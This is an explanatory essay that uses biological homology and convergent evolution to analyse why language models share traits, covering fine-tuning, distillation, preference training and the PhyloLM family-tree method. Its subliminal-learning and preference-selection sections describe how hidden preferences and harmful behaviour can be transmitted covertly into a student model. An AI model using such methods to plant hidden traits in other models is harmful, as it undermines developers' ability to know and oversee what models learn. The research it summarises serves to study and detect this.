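# Homology and convergent evolution as explanations of similar traits in language models

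## What biologists mean by homology and convergence

Homology is similarity between living things that comes from a common ancestor. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same sequence of bones, because all three animals descend from an early four-limbed vertebrate that had those bones. In convergent evolution, lineages that started out different independently evolve a similar trait under similar demands. Sharks and dolphins have much the same body shape, though sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals whose ancestors walked on land.

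The same question comes up about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models from different companies often give similar answers to questions about politics or ethics. The models might share some kind of ancestry, or separate training under similar pressures might have produced similar answers. The answers look the same either way, but the two explanations support very different conclusions about the next model somebody builds. Biologists have worked on their version of this problem for nearly two centuries and have already made many of the possible mistakes.

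### The terms

In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen defined "homologue" and "analogue" in the glossary of his *Lectures on Comparative Anatomy*. A homologue was "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". An analogue was a part with the same function as a part in another animal, whatever the structure of either. Analogy depends only on function, not on history. The wings of a bird and a butterfly are analogous because both are used for flight, though only the bird's wing has bones.

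Before Darwin published his theory, Owen judged whether two organs were "the same" by comparing them with an ideal body plan, the archetype. Darwin and his followers replaced the archetype with an ancestor. From then on, as *A Phenomenological and Dynamic View of Homology* recounts, homology was a sign of common descent.

In 1870 the zoologist Ray Lankester, in *On the use of the term Homology in modern Zoology*, complained that colleagues who accepted evolution still applied "homology" to parts that no common ancestor could have had. For example, birds and mammals both have hearts with four chambers, and anatomists matched the chambers one to one. Lankester argued that the common ancestor of birds and mammals probably had only three chambers, with a single ventricle. If so, the ventricles correspond as a whole and not each to each, and the division into two arose separately in the two groups.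 He proposed "homogeny" for likeness that comes from inheritance and "homoplasy" for close likeness that does not. "Homogeny" died out and "homology" took over its meaning, as *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons* (Moroz and Romanova, 2023) notes in its short history of the idea. Biologists still use "homoplasy".

Homoplasy is any similarity that two species did not inherit from a common ancestor. In convergence, the similar traits evolve independently from different starting points. The fin on a dolphin's back resembles a fish's, but the dolphin's ancestors on land had no such fin. In parallel evolution, the traits evolve independently from the same or closely related starting points. Several species of fruit fly, for example, have separately gained black spots on their wings, and *What to compare and how* attributes the spots to changes in the regulation of one gene, *yellow*, which all these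 flies already had. *Quantifying the extent of morphological homoplasy* lists reversal as another kind of homoplasy, in which a lineage returns to an earlier ancestral state.

Biologists disagree about where convergence stops and parallel evolution begins. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the late 1800s. David Jablonski's criterion is based only on the family tree, and a case is parallel if the lineages started from the same ancestral state. Under Stephen Jay Gould's criterion, a case is parallel if homologous developmental mechanisms produced the trait. The two criteria can conflict, and neither corresponds neatly to how closely related the animals are. The same change of a single amino acid affects coat colour in beach mice and mammoths, which are only distantly related, while populations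 within one species sometimes evolve the same appearance through different genes. Scossa and colleagues would rather call all of it convergence and then describe each case. That is reasonable for plant chemistry, but when ancestry is itself the question, Jablonski's criterion has the practical advantage of requiring only a tree and a guess at the ancestral states.

Some similarities fit none of these descriptions. Herring and smelt are only distantly related, but both have the same type of antifreeze protein. Their genes for it match so closely, even in noncoding stretches, that geneticists infer the gene moved from one fish to the other. This is horizontal transfer, the passage of a trait between lineages other than from parent to descendant. (Arctic and Antarctic fishes also have similar antifreeze proteins, but Scossa and colleagues count those as convergent.) The smelt's antifreeze is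 homoplasy by definition, because smelt and herring did not inherit it from a common ancestor. But it did not evolve independently either, so a scheme with only the categories "inherited" and "convergent" will misclassify it.

Historical linguists have long faced this problem. English *water*, German *Wasser* and Hittite *watar* descend from one ancestral word, but languages also borrow words from their neighbours, and these loanwords can make two languages look more closely related than they are. *Quantitative methods for Phylogenetic Inference in Historical Linguistics* (Rama, Kolachina and Bai, 2014) describes the usual remedy, which is to remove every known borrowing before drawing the tree. This works as long as linguists know which words are borrowed. Language models resemble languages more than animals in this respect, because developers can train one model on text that another model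 wrote.

### The same organ can be both

Whether the wings of birds and bats are homologous depends on whether they are compared as forelimbs or as wings. They are homologous as forelimbs because both derive from the forelimbs of a common ancestor, which walked on them. Both still have an upper arm bone, two forearm bones, a wrist and fingers. They are convergent as wings because that ancestor had no wings, and birds and bats evolved them separately. A bird flies on feathers attached to a reduced hand, while a bat flies on skin stretched between very long fingers.

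Lankester argued that the forelimbs of mammals and fishes are homologous only as appendages, because their common ancestor had nothing more elaborate to pass on. The forelimbs of mammals and lizards share more, since their common ancestor lived later and already had a simple skeleton and muscles in its limbs. Any detail that the ancestor lacked must have some other explanation. A claim of homology therefore always applies at a particular level of detail, and it can be true at a coarse level but false at a finer one.

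Eyes are the hardest case. According to *The new biology*, an influential 1977 survey concluded that light-sensing cells had evolved independently between 40 and 65 times. Then, in the 1990s, geneticists found that damage to corresponding versions of one gene, *Pax6*, causes similar eye defects in flies, mice and humans. *Primer and interviews* describes an experiment in which researchers switched on the mouse version in fruit fly larvae, in tissue that would have become other parts of the adult. The flies grew extra compound-eye facets there, even though the gene came from an animal with single-lens eyes.

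Shubin, Tabin and Carroll (2009), in *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty*, used the term "deep homology" for organs that evolved separately but are built with genetic circuits inherited from the same early animals. They apply it to eyes, limbs and beetle horns. The organs themselves need not be homologous. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* argues that *Pax6* is older than the eyes of either insects or vertebrates, and that each lineage recruited it independently. Another old gene, *Distal-less*, helps build the legs of land vertebrates, the tube feet of sea urchins and their relatives, and the eyespots on butterfly wings, but it would be odd to call a leg and an eyespot the same organ.

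Deep homology does weaken the argument from convergence, however. If two lineages built their eyes with the same inherited genes, the similarity may be due as much to those genes as to the demands of seeing. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* discusses the possibility that such similarities reflect old complexity that the lineages shared and each then modified, and adds that the supposed shared precursor is generally hard to identify. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and two eyes that both rely on *Pax6* count as more than one origin but somewhat less than two independent ones.

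### Testing a claim of homology

In 1982 the palaeontologist Colin Patterson set out three tests that a claim of homology has to pass: similarity, conjunction and congruence.

Similarity means likeness in position and detail, not just general resemblance. Moroz and Romanova use an older checklist of this kind to compare nerve cells. They check whether the cells sit in corresponding places, share special qualities (here, mainly the chemical they release), and have intermediate forms in related species. Using these criteria, biologists have traced one pair of serotonin-releasing cells, which helps start feeding in snails and sea slugs, to an ancestor that lived more than 380 million years ago.

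The conjunction test rules out homology between two parts if one animal has both, because they then cannot be the same part. Human arms and bird wings are homologous, but discovering a creature with both, such as the angel often used to illustrate the test, would refute that claim. Fore and hind legs fail the test because every horse has both, so their similarity needs an explanation other than descent from a single ancestral leg.

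The test of congruence is whether a trait groups species in the same way as their other traits do. A dolphin's back fin groups it with fishes, but its lungs, milk, warm blood and four-chambered heart group it with mammals. Biologists therefore classify the fin's similarity to a fish's fin as homoplasy. Rieppel (1993), in *The role of paleontological data in testing homology by congruence*, argues more generally that a perceived similarity is only a conjecture of homology. The information about descent lies in how one trait relates to all the others.

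Similarity alone does not establish homology, because traits that evolved in parallel pass that test too. The wing spots of two fruit fly species can match in position, colour and the gene responsible, and still have evolved separately. They also pass the conjunction test. Only their distribution over the family tree shows that they arose twice, when close relatives of each species lack the spots. Even a match in every detail does not prove inheritance, since the beach mice and the mammoths match down to a single amino acid that they did not inherit from a common ancestor.

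Congruence is a reliable test only if the traits vary independently. A dolphin's fin, flippers, smooth outline and lack of hind legs all go with life in the water, so someone who scored only those four traits would find that they all support the same wrong evolutionary tree. A useful test needs many traits, most of them unrelated to the selective pressure that might have caused the similarity.

### Why the number of origins matters

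Deer, cattle, antelopes and pigs all inherited their hooves from a common ancestor. The large number of hoofed species is therefore very weak evidence that hooves are useful. It shows only that hooves were not harmful enough to wipe out the animals that had them. The lineage may have multiplied for reasons unrelated to its hooves.

The body shape of sharks and dolphins is better evidence, though from far fewer cases, because they evolved the same shape from different starting points. Suppose that a useless trait turns up by accident in one lineage out of ten. The probability that five lineages would all acquire it separately by accident is one in 100,000. If the five inherited it from one ancestor, the accident had to happen only once, so the probability is one in ten however many descendants there are. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many times the trait arose separately,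 and counting species instead can make a coincidence look like a general rule.

If a trait has arisen separately enough times, we can infer that some pressure favours it. Someone who knew no physics could compare the shapes and ancestry of sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs, which were extinct reptiles, and work out that something about fast swimming favours the outline they share. People who want to predict what advanced AI systems will be like are in a similar position. They do not know the laws that govern such systems, but they can look for traits that arise repeatedly in systems with separate histories. Such a trait would point to a pressure that future systems are likely to meet too, whereas a trait that spread from one source would not.

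Scossa and colleagues criticize biologists for attributing nearly every case of convergence to selective pressure, when constraint and chance can also make a trait evolve repeatedly. Selection is a convincing explanation for C4 photosynthesis, a more elaborate way for plants to capture carbon, which has evolved at least 61 times with varying enzymes and anatomy. But caffeine appears in scattered groups of flowering plants partly because the chemical route to it is short, and because many plants happened to keep suitable members of one old gene family.

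Every convergence also depends on something the lineages already shared. Sharks and dolphins are both vertebrates, and the backbone is part of what makes their body shape possible. Jellyfish are subject to the same laws of hydrodynamics but look nothing like sharks. Lankester wrote in 1870 that homoplasy needs "a likeness of material to begin with". Once a lineage meets the necessary starting conditions, the outcome is highly predictable, but it is often unclear what those conditions are. Convergence also affects only some features. A dolphin's shape has come to resemble a shark's, but there is no reason to expect the same of its immune cells. An observed convergence therefore supports predictions only about lineages that meet the same starting conditions. Separately trained language models all started from text that humans wrote, so if they agree on some value, the agreement may not extend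 to a system that did not start from such text.

### How a language model is made, and what a value is in one

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A developer first sets the weights at random, so the model produces gibberish. During pretraining, a computer takes a passage from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After trillions of fragments, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including a racist's or a saint's.

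Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains it further on requests paired with good replies. In preference training, people or other models compare several replies to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Post-training is the stage where a developer's views about how the assistant should behave most directly affect the model.

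Language models can descend from one another in a fairly literal sense, called weight descent here, because developers often start a new model from the trained weights of an old one. Two models that began from separate random weights have no common ancestor in this sense, but they are not fully independent if they learned from much of the same text or from the output of the same older model.

A trait of a model is any feature of its behaviour or internal workings that researchers can measure repeatedly. A value trait is one that they measure through choices or judgements about what is good or preferable. For example, a researcher might describe a doctor whose patient's family wants her to withhold a grim diagnosis, and ask the model whether the doctor should (A) tell the patient or (B) keep silent. Because models usually generate text with some randomness, the researcher asks a hundred times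 and records how often the model chooses telling, say 83 times. She then swaps the order of the options and rewords the story. If the model still picks (A) 83 times when (A) means silence, she has measured a habit of picking the first option rather than a value. The proportions that stay stable under these changes, across several hundred dilemmas, make up a profile, and the distance between two models' profiles is a measure of how similar their values are.

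Whether two models are alike again depends on how finely the trait is described. Both may favour honesty over a set of dilemmas as a whole but disagree about this doctor. Some models will decline to choose and reply that they have no opinions. Post-training can instil that reply, so it is also a trait, and the researcher has to decide whether to count it as an answer or treat it as missing.

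## How traits pass from one language model to another

One model can influence another through its weights or its text. Influence through weights requires a developer to start a new model from them, but anyone can train on the text, including a rival who never sees the weights. Two models can also come to resemble each other without either influencing the other, because their developers trained them on the same web pages or rewarded the same kind of answer.

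### Fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training used. The new model descends from the old one in the ordinary sense, because it starts as an exact copy of its parent and keeps every trait that the further training doesn't remove. The parent often still exists, and if its developer published the weights, researchers can test it alongside its descendants. Biologists can almost never do this with an ancestor.

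Values can survive a good deal of fine-tuning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score replies in place of human raters during preference training. Developers make a reward model by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of replies with the better one marked. Christian and colleagues compared how ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

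The reward models might have differed because their developers fine-tuned them differently, so Christian and colleagues trained their own on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, and never closed. Other runs suggested that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already had the same leanings before any instruction tuning. A Llama-based reward model's preference for "freedom" is therefore largely inherited, and when two such reward models share it, the similarity is a case of homology. However, the controlled runs covered only two dimensions of value and only one-word answers.

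Fine-tuning can also give two related models a trait that their ancestor lacked. For example, two companies might download the same base model, which will continue a political rant from either side, and each train it to decline political questions. This is parallel evolution, because similar training changed the same starting point in the same way. The refusal arose separately in each model, but both times it depended on whatever in the base model made it easy to learn. The same refusal in two models with unrelated bases would be better evidence that developers' training tends to produce it.

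Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one. In the simplest version, a program averages the weights position by position. The models must have the same shape, and the method normally works only if they all come from the same base model, because separately trained models use the same position for different things. A merged model therefore descends from several parents, which are usually close relatives. A trait that all the parents share will probably survive, but a trait that only one parent has may weaken or disappear. Merging also rejoins branches that had separated, so a family tree can't accurately show the ancestry of merged models.

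### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main website where developers share models, and uploaders can tag a model with the name of the one they fine-tuned. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (August 2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these tags to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

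Laufer and colleagues measured how similar related models are by comparing their metadata, the short structured records that list a model's licence, languages, task and other details. They counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight than common ones, and computed how closely the weighted counts of two records matched. They did not run the models, and two models with opposite politics could have nearly identical records, so the results do not directly measure similarity in behaviour.

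Related models had more similar records than random pairs. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, so they must have changed in the same direction. Random copying errors would have had the opposite effect, because each fine-tune would differ from the parent only by its own errors but from its sibling by both sets.

The individual labels show the direction of change. About 15% of fine-tunes had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone, and documentation fell to about half the parent's length. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and the habits of open-source developers caused these changes, which would make them an example of parallel evolution on a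 very large scale. Software that writes documentation automatically may explain some of the change, since about 30% of derivative models had documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

The trees omit whatever uploaders did not record, and some of what they did record. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of the similarity analysis so that each model would have one parent. Two sizes of Qwen1.5 appear as founders of unrelated families because each is its own base model, even though the same company made both. Models with unpublished weights, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are missing. The largest gap for studying values is that trees of fine-tunes do not link a model to the other models whose text it learned from.

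### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Sometimes the student learns only from text the teacher wrote. A developer with full access to the teacher can instead train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word fragment, which contain much more information than the text alone. No weights are copied in either case, so distillation is horizontal transfer, like the smelt's acquisition of the herring's antifreeze gene. The student can pick up any trait that affects the teacher's outputs, such as its style, its skills or its habit of refusing certain requests.

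Some developers openly train one model on another's output. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Llama and Qwen that it had fine-tuned on text from its own reasoning model, R1. The Llama version has Meta's model as its parent and R1 as its teacher, so someone who knew only its descent would look to Meta rather than DeepSeek for the source of its reasoning style.

Distillation from a rival's model is much harder to document. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are allegations by competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind them. If they are true, some of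 the agreement between Chinese and American models could come from copying. But they would not be evidence that the models' values were copied, because the developers might have collected mostly programming and mathematics.

Distillation also happens by accident, when text from one model ends up on the web and another developer collects it for pretraining. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (Milička, 2024) gives the example of Sydney, the strange and headstrong persona of Microsoft's first Bing chatbot. Microsoft toned the persona down over several months, but users had already posted their conversations with it. According to Milička, models trained after April 2023 learned the persona from these posts, and users can get them to reproduce it. His source is a pseudonymous social media thread, so the evidence is anecdotal. The account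 is still plausible, because no common pressure would lead separate models to develop the same persona independently.

### Subliminal learning

In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from training data that seems unrelated to them. They told a teacher that it loved owls and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. According to Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without this training. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been told about owls did not acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning. They also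 found it when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning, and when the trait was harmful behaviour. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

The transfer worked mainly when teacher and student had the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. Suppose the teacher is the base model with a small change to its weights, and the student starts as an unchanged copy of the base model. Under suitable conditions, a small training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. A student that starts from other weights can learn to produce the same numbers through weight changes unrelated to owls.

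In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activity in roughly one fixed direction. The shift slightly changes which numbers the model produces, and a student with the same base learns to imitate those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats. When they removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, the numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. The direction depends on the model. In the open model OLMo, the shift for a given trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same instruction.

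Later experiments mostly support the idea that a shared base matters. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and a Qwen student trained on those answers got better at counting letters, rising from about 27% to nearly 60% accuracy in one setup. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's text, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

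A shared base is not sufficient, though. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with several models, always giving teacher and student the same base. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait. Even with Qwen, a few animals became less popular after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them.

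Traits can also pass between models that do not share a base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used Pythia, a set of small research models with variants that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their training text, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain among successes of about 35 percentage points. With the same initial weights but a different text order, the figures were 47% and 6 points. With both different, they were 19% and less than 1 point. Some transfer between separately initialized models therefore does occur, but in this setting it is usually tiny. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a similar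 contrast in larger models, where numbers from a Qwen teacher had an effect of a few percent on a Llama student and 57 to 80% on a Qwen student.

The pattern changes when the student can learn from the teacher's full probabilities. Tang and colleagues then found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But much of this signal was less hidden than in the number lists, because the teacher gave raised probabilities to animal names even though the text mentioned no animals. Excluding those names from the training signal greatly reduced the transfer.

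The training method matters too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief and colleagues argued that the effect is a by-product of low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by letting the weights change in only a few directions. Feng and colleagues agree that low-rank training strengthens the effect. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher told to love cats, their most restricted student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change freely. But they found that unrestricted training also transmits the preference when given far more data, and Tang and colleagues produced the effect with unrestricted training in Pythia. The effect is therefore not only a by-product of low-rank training, although its size in a laboratory's normal training is uncertain.

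Draganov and colleagues transferred a teacher's secret preference to students from other model families, but this may not contradict the finding about shared bases. They had the teacher answer ordinary questions and filtered out every answer that seemed to hint at the preference. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often still identify the preference from the remaining answers, so the students may simply have learned it from their content.

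A teacher's text can thus influence a student through its meaning, which works for any student, or through statistical quirks, which work mainly for students with the same base model as the teacher. The quirks make ancestry harder to reconstruct because they lead to the strongest horizontal transfer between closely related models, where it is easiest to mistake for inheritance.

### Preference data, raters and written guidelines

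Preference training resembles natural selection more closely than any other stage does, because it acts on the replies that a model already produces. Christian and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result:

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

The reward is the reply's score, β sets how strongly the score counts, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the outcome depends on both ancestry and pressure. Suppose two base models are given the case of the doctor with the grim diagnosis, and one advises telling the patient 80% of the time and the other 20%. If the reward multiplies the odds of that advice by four, the models end at 94% and 50%, still far apart even though both moved in the same direction. If it multiplies the odds by 100, they end at 99.8% and 96%, and it would be hard to tell from their answers that they started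 out so different.

This second outcome is convergence. It can happen without shared data if developers hire raters with similar tastes or write similar guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave, and both include honesty. If the two companies' models both advise the doctor to tell the patient, one explanation is that both companies wanted honest models and trained for honesty. The agreement would then be evidence about what AI companies currently want, but only weak evidence about a system whose makers wanted something else. It would be even weaker evidence if one company had copied its guidelines from the other, because the pressure toward honesty would then have a single source.

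Preference data can also transmit traits from a particular model. If a language model rated the data, its preferences pass to every model trained on those ratings, which is horizontal transfer. A model can also transmit a trait by selecting data, without writing or rating any of it. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, in which a model instructed to hold some bias is used to select the pairs that best fit that bias from an existing preference dataset. A student trained on the selected pairs can acquire the bias. A developer could therefore import a trait from another model by using that model to clean up a dataset that people wrote.

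### Is a shared corpus an ancestor or an environment?

In the most common case, which is also the hardest to classify, two developers start from separate random weights and train on much of the same web text. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and Milička argues that this is one reason language models are not independent of one another. PhyloLM, a method that draws family trees from models' sampled text, placed models trained on Common Crawl in the same cluster.

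The best argument for calling the corpus an ancestor is that it contained the trait before either model existed. People have written many web pages in favour of telling patients the truth, and a model that learns to continue those pages later gives the same opinion as an assistant. An environment is different, since water favours a streamlined body but contains no plan for one. A corpus also transmits arbitrary details, such as the persona of Sydney, and biologists look for such details when they suspect copying. Tang and colleagues found a further hint in small OLMo models, where subliminal transfer succeeded in 48% of runs when teacher and student shared a corpus but not their initial weights, and in 37% when they shared initial weights but not a corpus. The difference is small, and they designed the test to detect transfer, not to rank its causes. Still, a common corpus seems to have made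 those models at least as closely related, for this purpose, as common initial weights did.

On the other side, a corpus does not behave, so it cannot have a value trait as a parent model can. The web also contains arguments for lying to patients, along with almost every other opinion that anyone has held, and something has to determine which of these the finished model expresses. Pretraining adjusts random weights until they predict the text well, rather than copying out one of these opinions, and some of what results is not written on any page. For example, a model trained on records of chess games can learn to track the position of every piece, although the records list only the moves. The model develops this ability because it helps predict the text, much as dolphins evolved their shape because it helps them swim. If two models both have the ability, it is natural to call this convergence.

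Suppose two models trained from scratch on the same web text both advise the doctor to tell the patient. The trait arose twice, by convergence, if the text counts as the models' environment, but only once, by inheritance, if it counts as their ancestor. If a hundred more models trained on the same text gave the same advice, the trait would have 102 origins on the first reading and still one on the second.

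Much of the disagreement goes away once we say which accident we want to rule out. The advice might be a fluke of one training run's random initial weights. Two runs are separate trials, so their agreement makes this explanation less likely. The advice might also be a fluke of the corpus, which happened to contain many pages by people who value candour. Both models learned from those pages, so they count as one trial, and their agreement doesn't help rule this out.

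People who want to predict the values of future AI systems mostly need to rule out that a trait in current models is a fluke of their corpus, because future systems may learn from different text or from something other than text. They are safer treating a shared corpus as a common ancestor whenever its text expresses the trait, and calling a trait convergent only if models need it to predict the text but the text doesn't express it. Most value traits will then count as inherited, since people often write about right and wrong. Real corpora overlap only in part, so the number of separate origins will usually be between one and the number of models, but it is hard to determine because many developers keep their corpora secret.

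Agreement between models is not enough to determine that number. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that models may give the same answer because they reasoned independently, saw the same benchmark questions in training, or inherited something from a shared training process. They therefore studied mistakes, because independent models should rarely fail the same easy question, and when they do, they should not keep choosing the same wrong option. Among 18 models from six families, they found more shared failures than they would expect from independent models. Their test can detect dependence but not identify its source, which could be common text, distillation or similar post-training. It also needs questions with known answers, so it can't be applied to the doctor's dilemma.

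## PhyloLM: a family tree built from sampled text

Outsiders rarely learn what text a company trained its model on, or which other models it built on. But anyone with access to a model can repeatedly give it the start of a sentence and see how it continues. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) uses these continuations to draw family trees of language models, with a method taken from population genetics. The paper was presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

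### Models as populations

Geneticists can compare two populations by how common the variants of a gene are in each. The ABO blood group gene, for example, has three main variants, or alleles, whose frequencies vary around the world. Two populations that separated recently should still have similar frequencies for most genes.

PhyloLM treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene, and a continuation as an allele. Each sample corresponds to one individual. The analogy works because a model can usually continue a prompt in more than one way. Given "She put the kettle on the", a model might write "stove" in 90 samples out of 100 and "hob" in the other 10, just as a population might carry one allele at a frequency of 90% and another at 10%.

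Yax and colleagues took their prompts from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and MBXP, a set of programming problems. They picked lines at random and cut each one off between the 20th and the 100th character, often mid-word. One prompt was "# Ignatius and the P", which the first Llama model continued with "igeo" (presumably the start of "Pigeon") and GPT-4 with "arli".

A useful prompt gets completions that vary between models, but not too much. Nearly every model completes "May the force be with" with "you", so that prompt can't separate them. If every model wrote something different, close relatives would look as far apart as unrelated models. Yax and colleagues also used recent datasets to avoid text that some models had memorized. It is doubtful that this worked for the maths prompts, because OpenWebMath is an extract from Common Crawl, which many developers train on.

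Models also split text into fragments differently. One model might write "Biden" as a single fragment and another as "Bi" then "den", and comparing only the first fragments would count these as different answers. Yax and colleagues therefore had each model produce at least four fragments and compared only the first four characters, which are "Bide" in both cases.

PhyloLM uses 128 prompts and 32 samples per prompt, a setting chosen after testing many combinations on five small OpenAI models. More prompts made the results more stable, and more samples brought the results closer to those of a much larger run with 2,048 prompts and 128 samples each. The smaller setting takes 4,096 short queries per model, roughly a tenth of the text needed to run MMLU, a standard benchmark of exam questions.

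### The distance, with an example

To compare models A and B, multiply the probability that A gives to a continuation by the probability that B gives to the same continuation, and add up these products over all continuations of all prompts. Call the total A·B. The totals A·A and B·B come from multiplying each model's probabilities by themselves. Then

S(A, B) = A·B ÷ √(A·A × B·B)

D(A, B) = −log S(A, B)

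The similarity S equals 1 if the two models have identical probabilities and 0 if they never give the same continuation. The distance D grows from 0 without limit as S falls from 1 to 0. D is the Nei distance, which the geneticist Masatoshi Nei proposed in 1972 for comparing populations.

Suppose there are only two prompts, each with two possible continuations, say "stove" or "hob" for the first and "garage" or "street" for the second. Model A gives the first pair probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second pair 0.7 and 0.3. Model B gives 0.8 and 0.2, then 0.6 and 0.4. Model C gives 0.2 and 0.8, then 0.5 and 0.5. For A and B, the sum of products is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.28. Since A·A is 1.40 and B·B is 1.20, S is 1.28 ÷ √(1.40 × 1.20), or 0.988. C·C is 1.18, and the same calculation for the other pairs gives the rest of this table.

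| Pair | Sum of products | Similarity S | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.28 | 0.988 | 0.013 |
| A and C | 0.76 | 0.591 | 0.525 |
| B and C | 0.82 | 0.689 | 0.372 |

The distances depend heavily on the prompts. If we add "May the force be with" as a third prompt and all three models answer "you" every time, the distance between A and C drops from 0.525 to 0.262. Distances can therefore be compared only if they were computed from the same prompts. Yax and colleagues found that models looked more alike on the programming prompts than on the maths prompts, probably because the strict format of code leaves fewer ways to continue it.

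They also depend on the number of samples. If two identical models had 50 equally likely continuations for every prompt, then with one sample each they would match on only about one prompt in 50 and look almost unrelated. With 32 samples each, their estimated similarity would still be only about 0.4, when the true value is 1. With two equally likely continuations per prompt instead of 50, the estimate would be about 0.97. So a model with very varied output will look distant from every other model, even an identical copy of itself.

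In genetics, the logarithm is justified by a simple theory in which every mutation creates a new allele. Under that theory, the expected similarity S of two separated populations falls by the same proportion in each generation, so −log S rises steadily with the time since they split. Training has no comparable constant rate of change, since a short fine-tuning run can change a model's continuations more than a long one, depending on the data. A PhyloLM distance therefore can't be converted into time or an amount of training.

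### Neighbour joining

Neighbour joining is an algorithm that turns a table of distances into a tree. Nei and his colleague Naruya Saitou published it in 1987. It starts with every model attached to one central point, like the spokes of a wheel. Among n models, it then calculates for each pair

Q(A, B) = (n − 2) × D(A, B) − R(A) − R(B)

where R(A) is the sum of A's distances to all the other models. The algorithm joins the pair with the lowest Q at a new branching point, works out the distance from that point to each remaining model, and repeats the process until the tree is complete.

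The algorithm subtracts the two sums because the closest pair are not always siblings. Suppose a developer fine-tunes two copies of a base model, one lightly and one heavily. The heavily trained copy may end up far from every other model, so the lightly trained copy may be closer to an unrelated model than to its sibling. Subtracting the heavily trained copy's large R compensates for the distance added by its training.

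We can add a fourth model, E, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for the first prompt and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. Its distances are 0.439 to A, 0.290 to B and 0.017 to C. For A and B, Q is 2 × 0.013 − 0.977 − 0.675, or −1.626. Q is the same for C and E, and about −0.84 for each of the other four pairs. The algorithm therefore puts A and B together at one end of the tree and C and E at the other, as we would expect.

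B's branch has a negative length, −0.069. In the table for three models, the distance from A to C is 0.525, but the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to only 0.385. On a tree with non-negative branches, the path from A to C can't be longer than a detour through B, so no such tree fits these numbers exactly.

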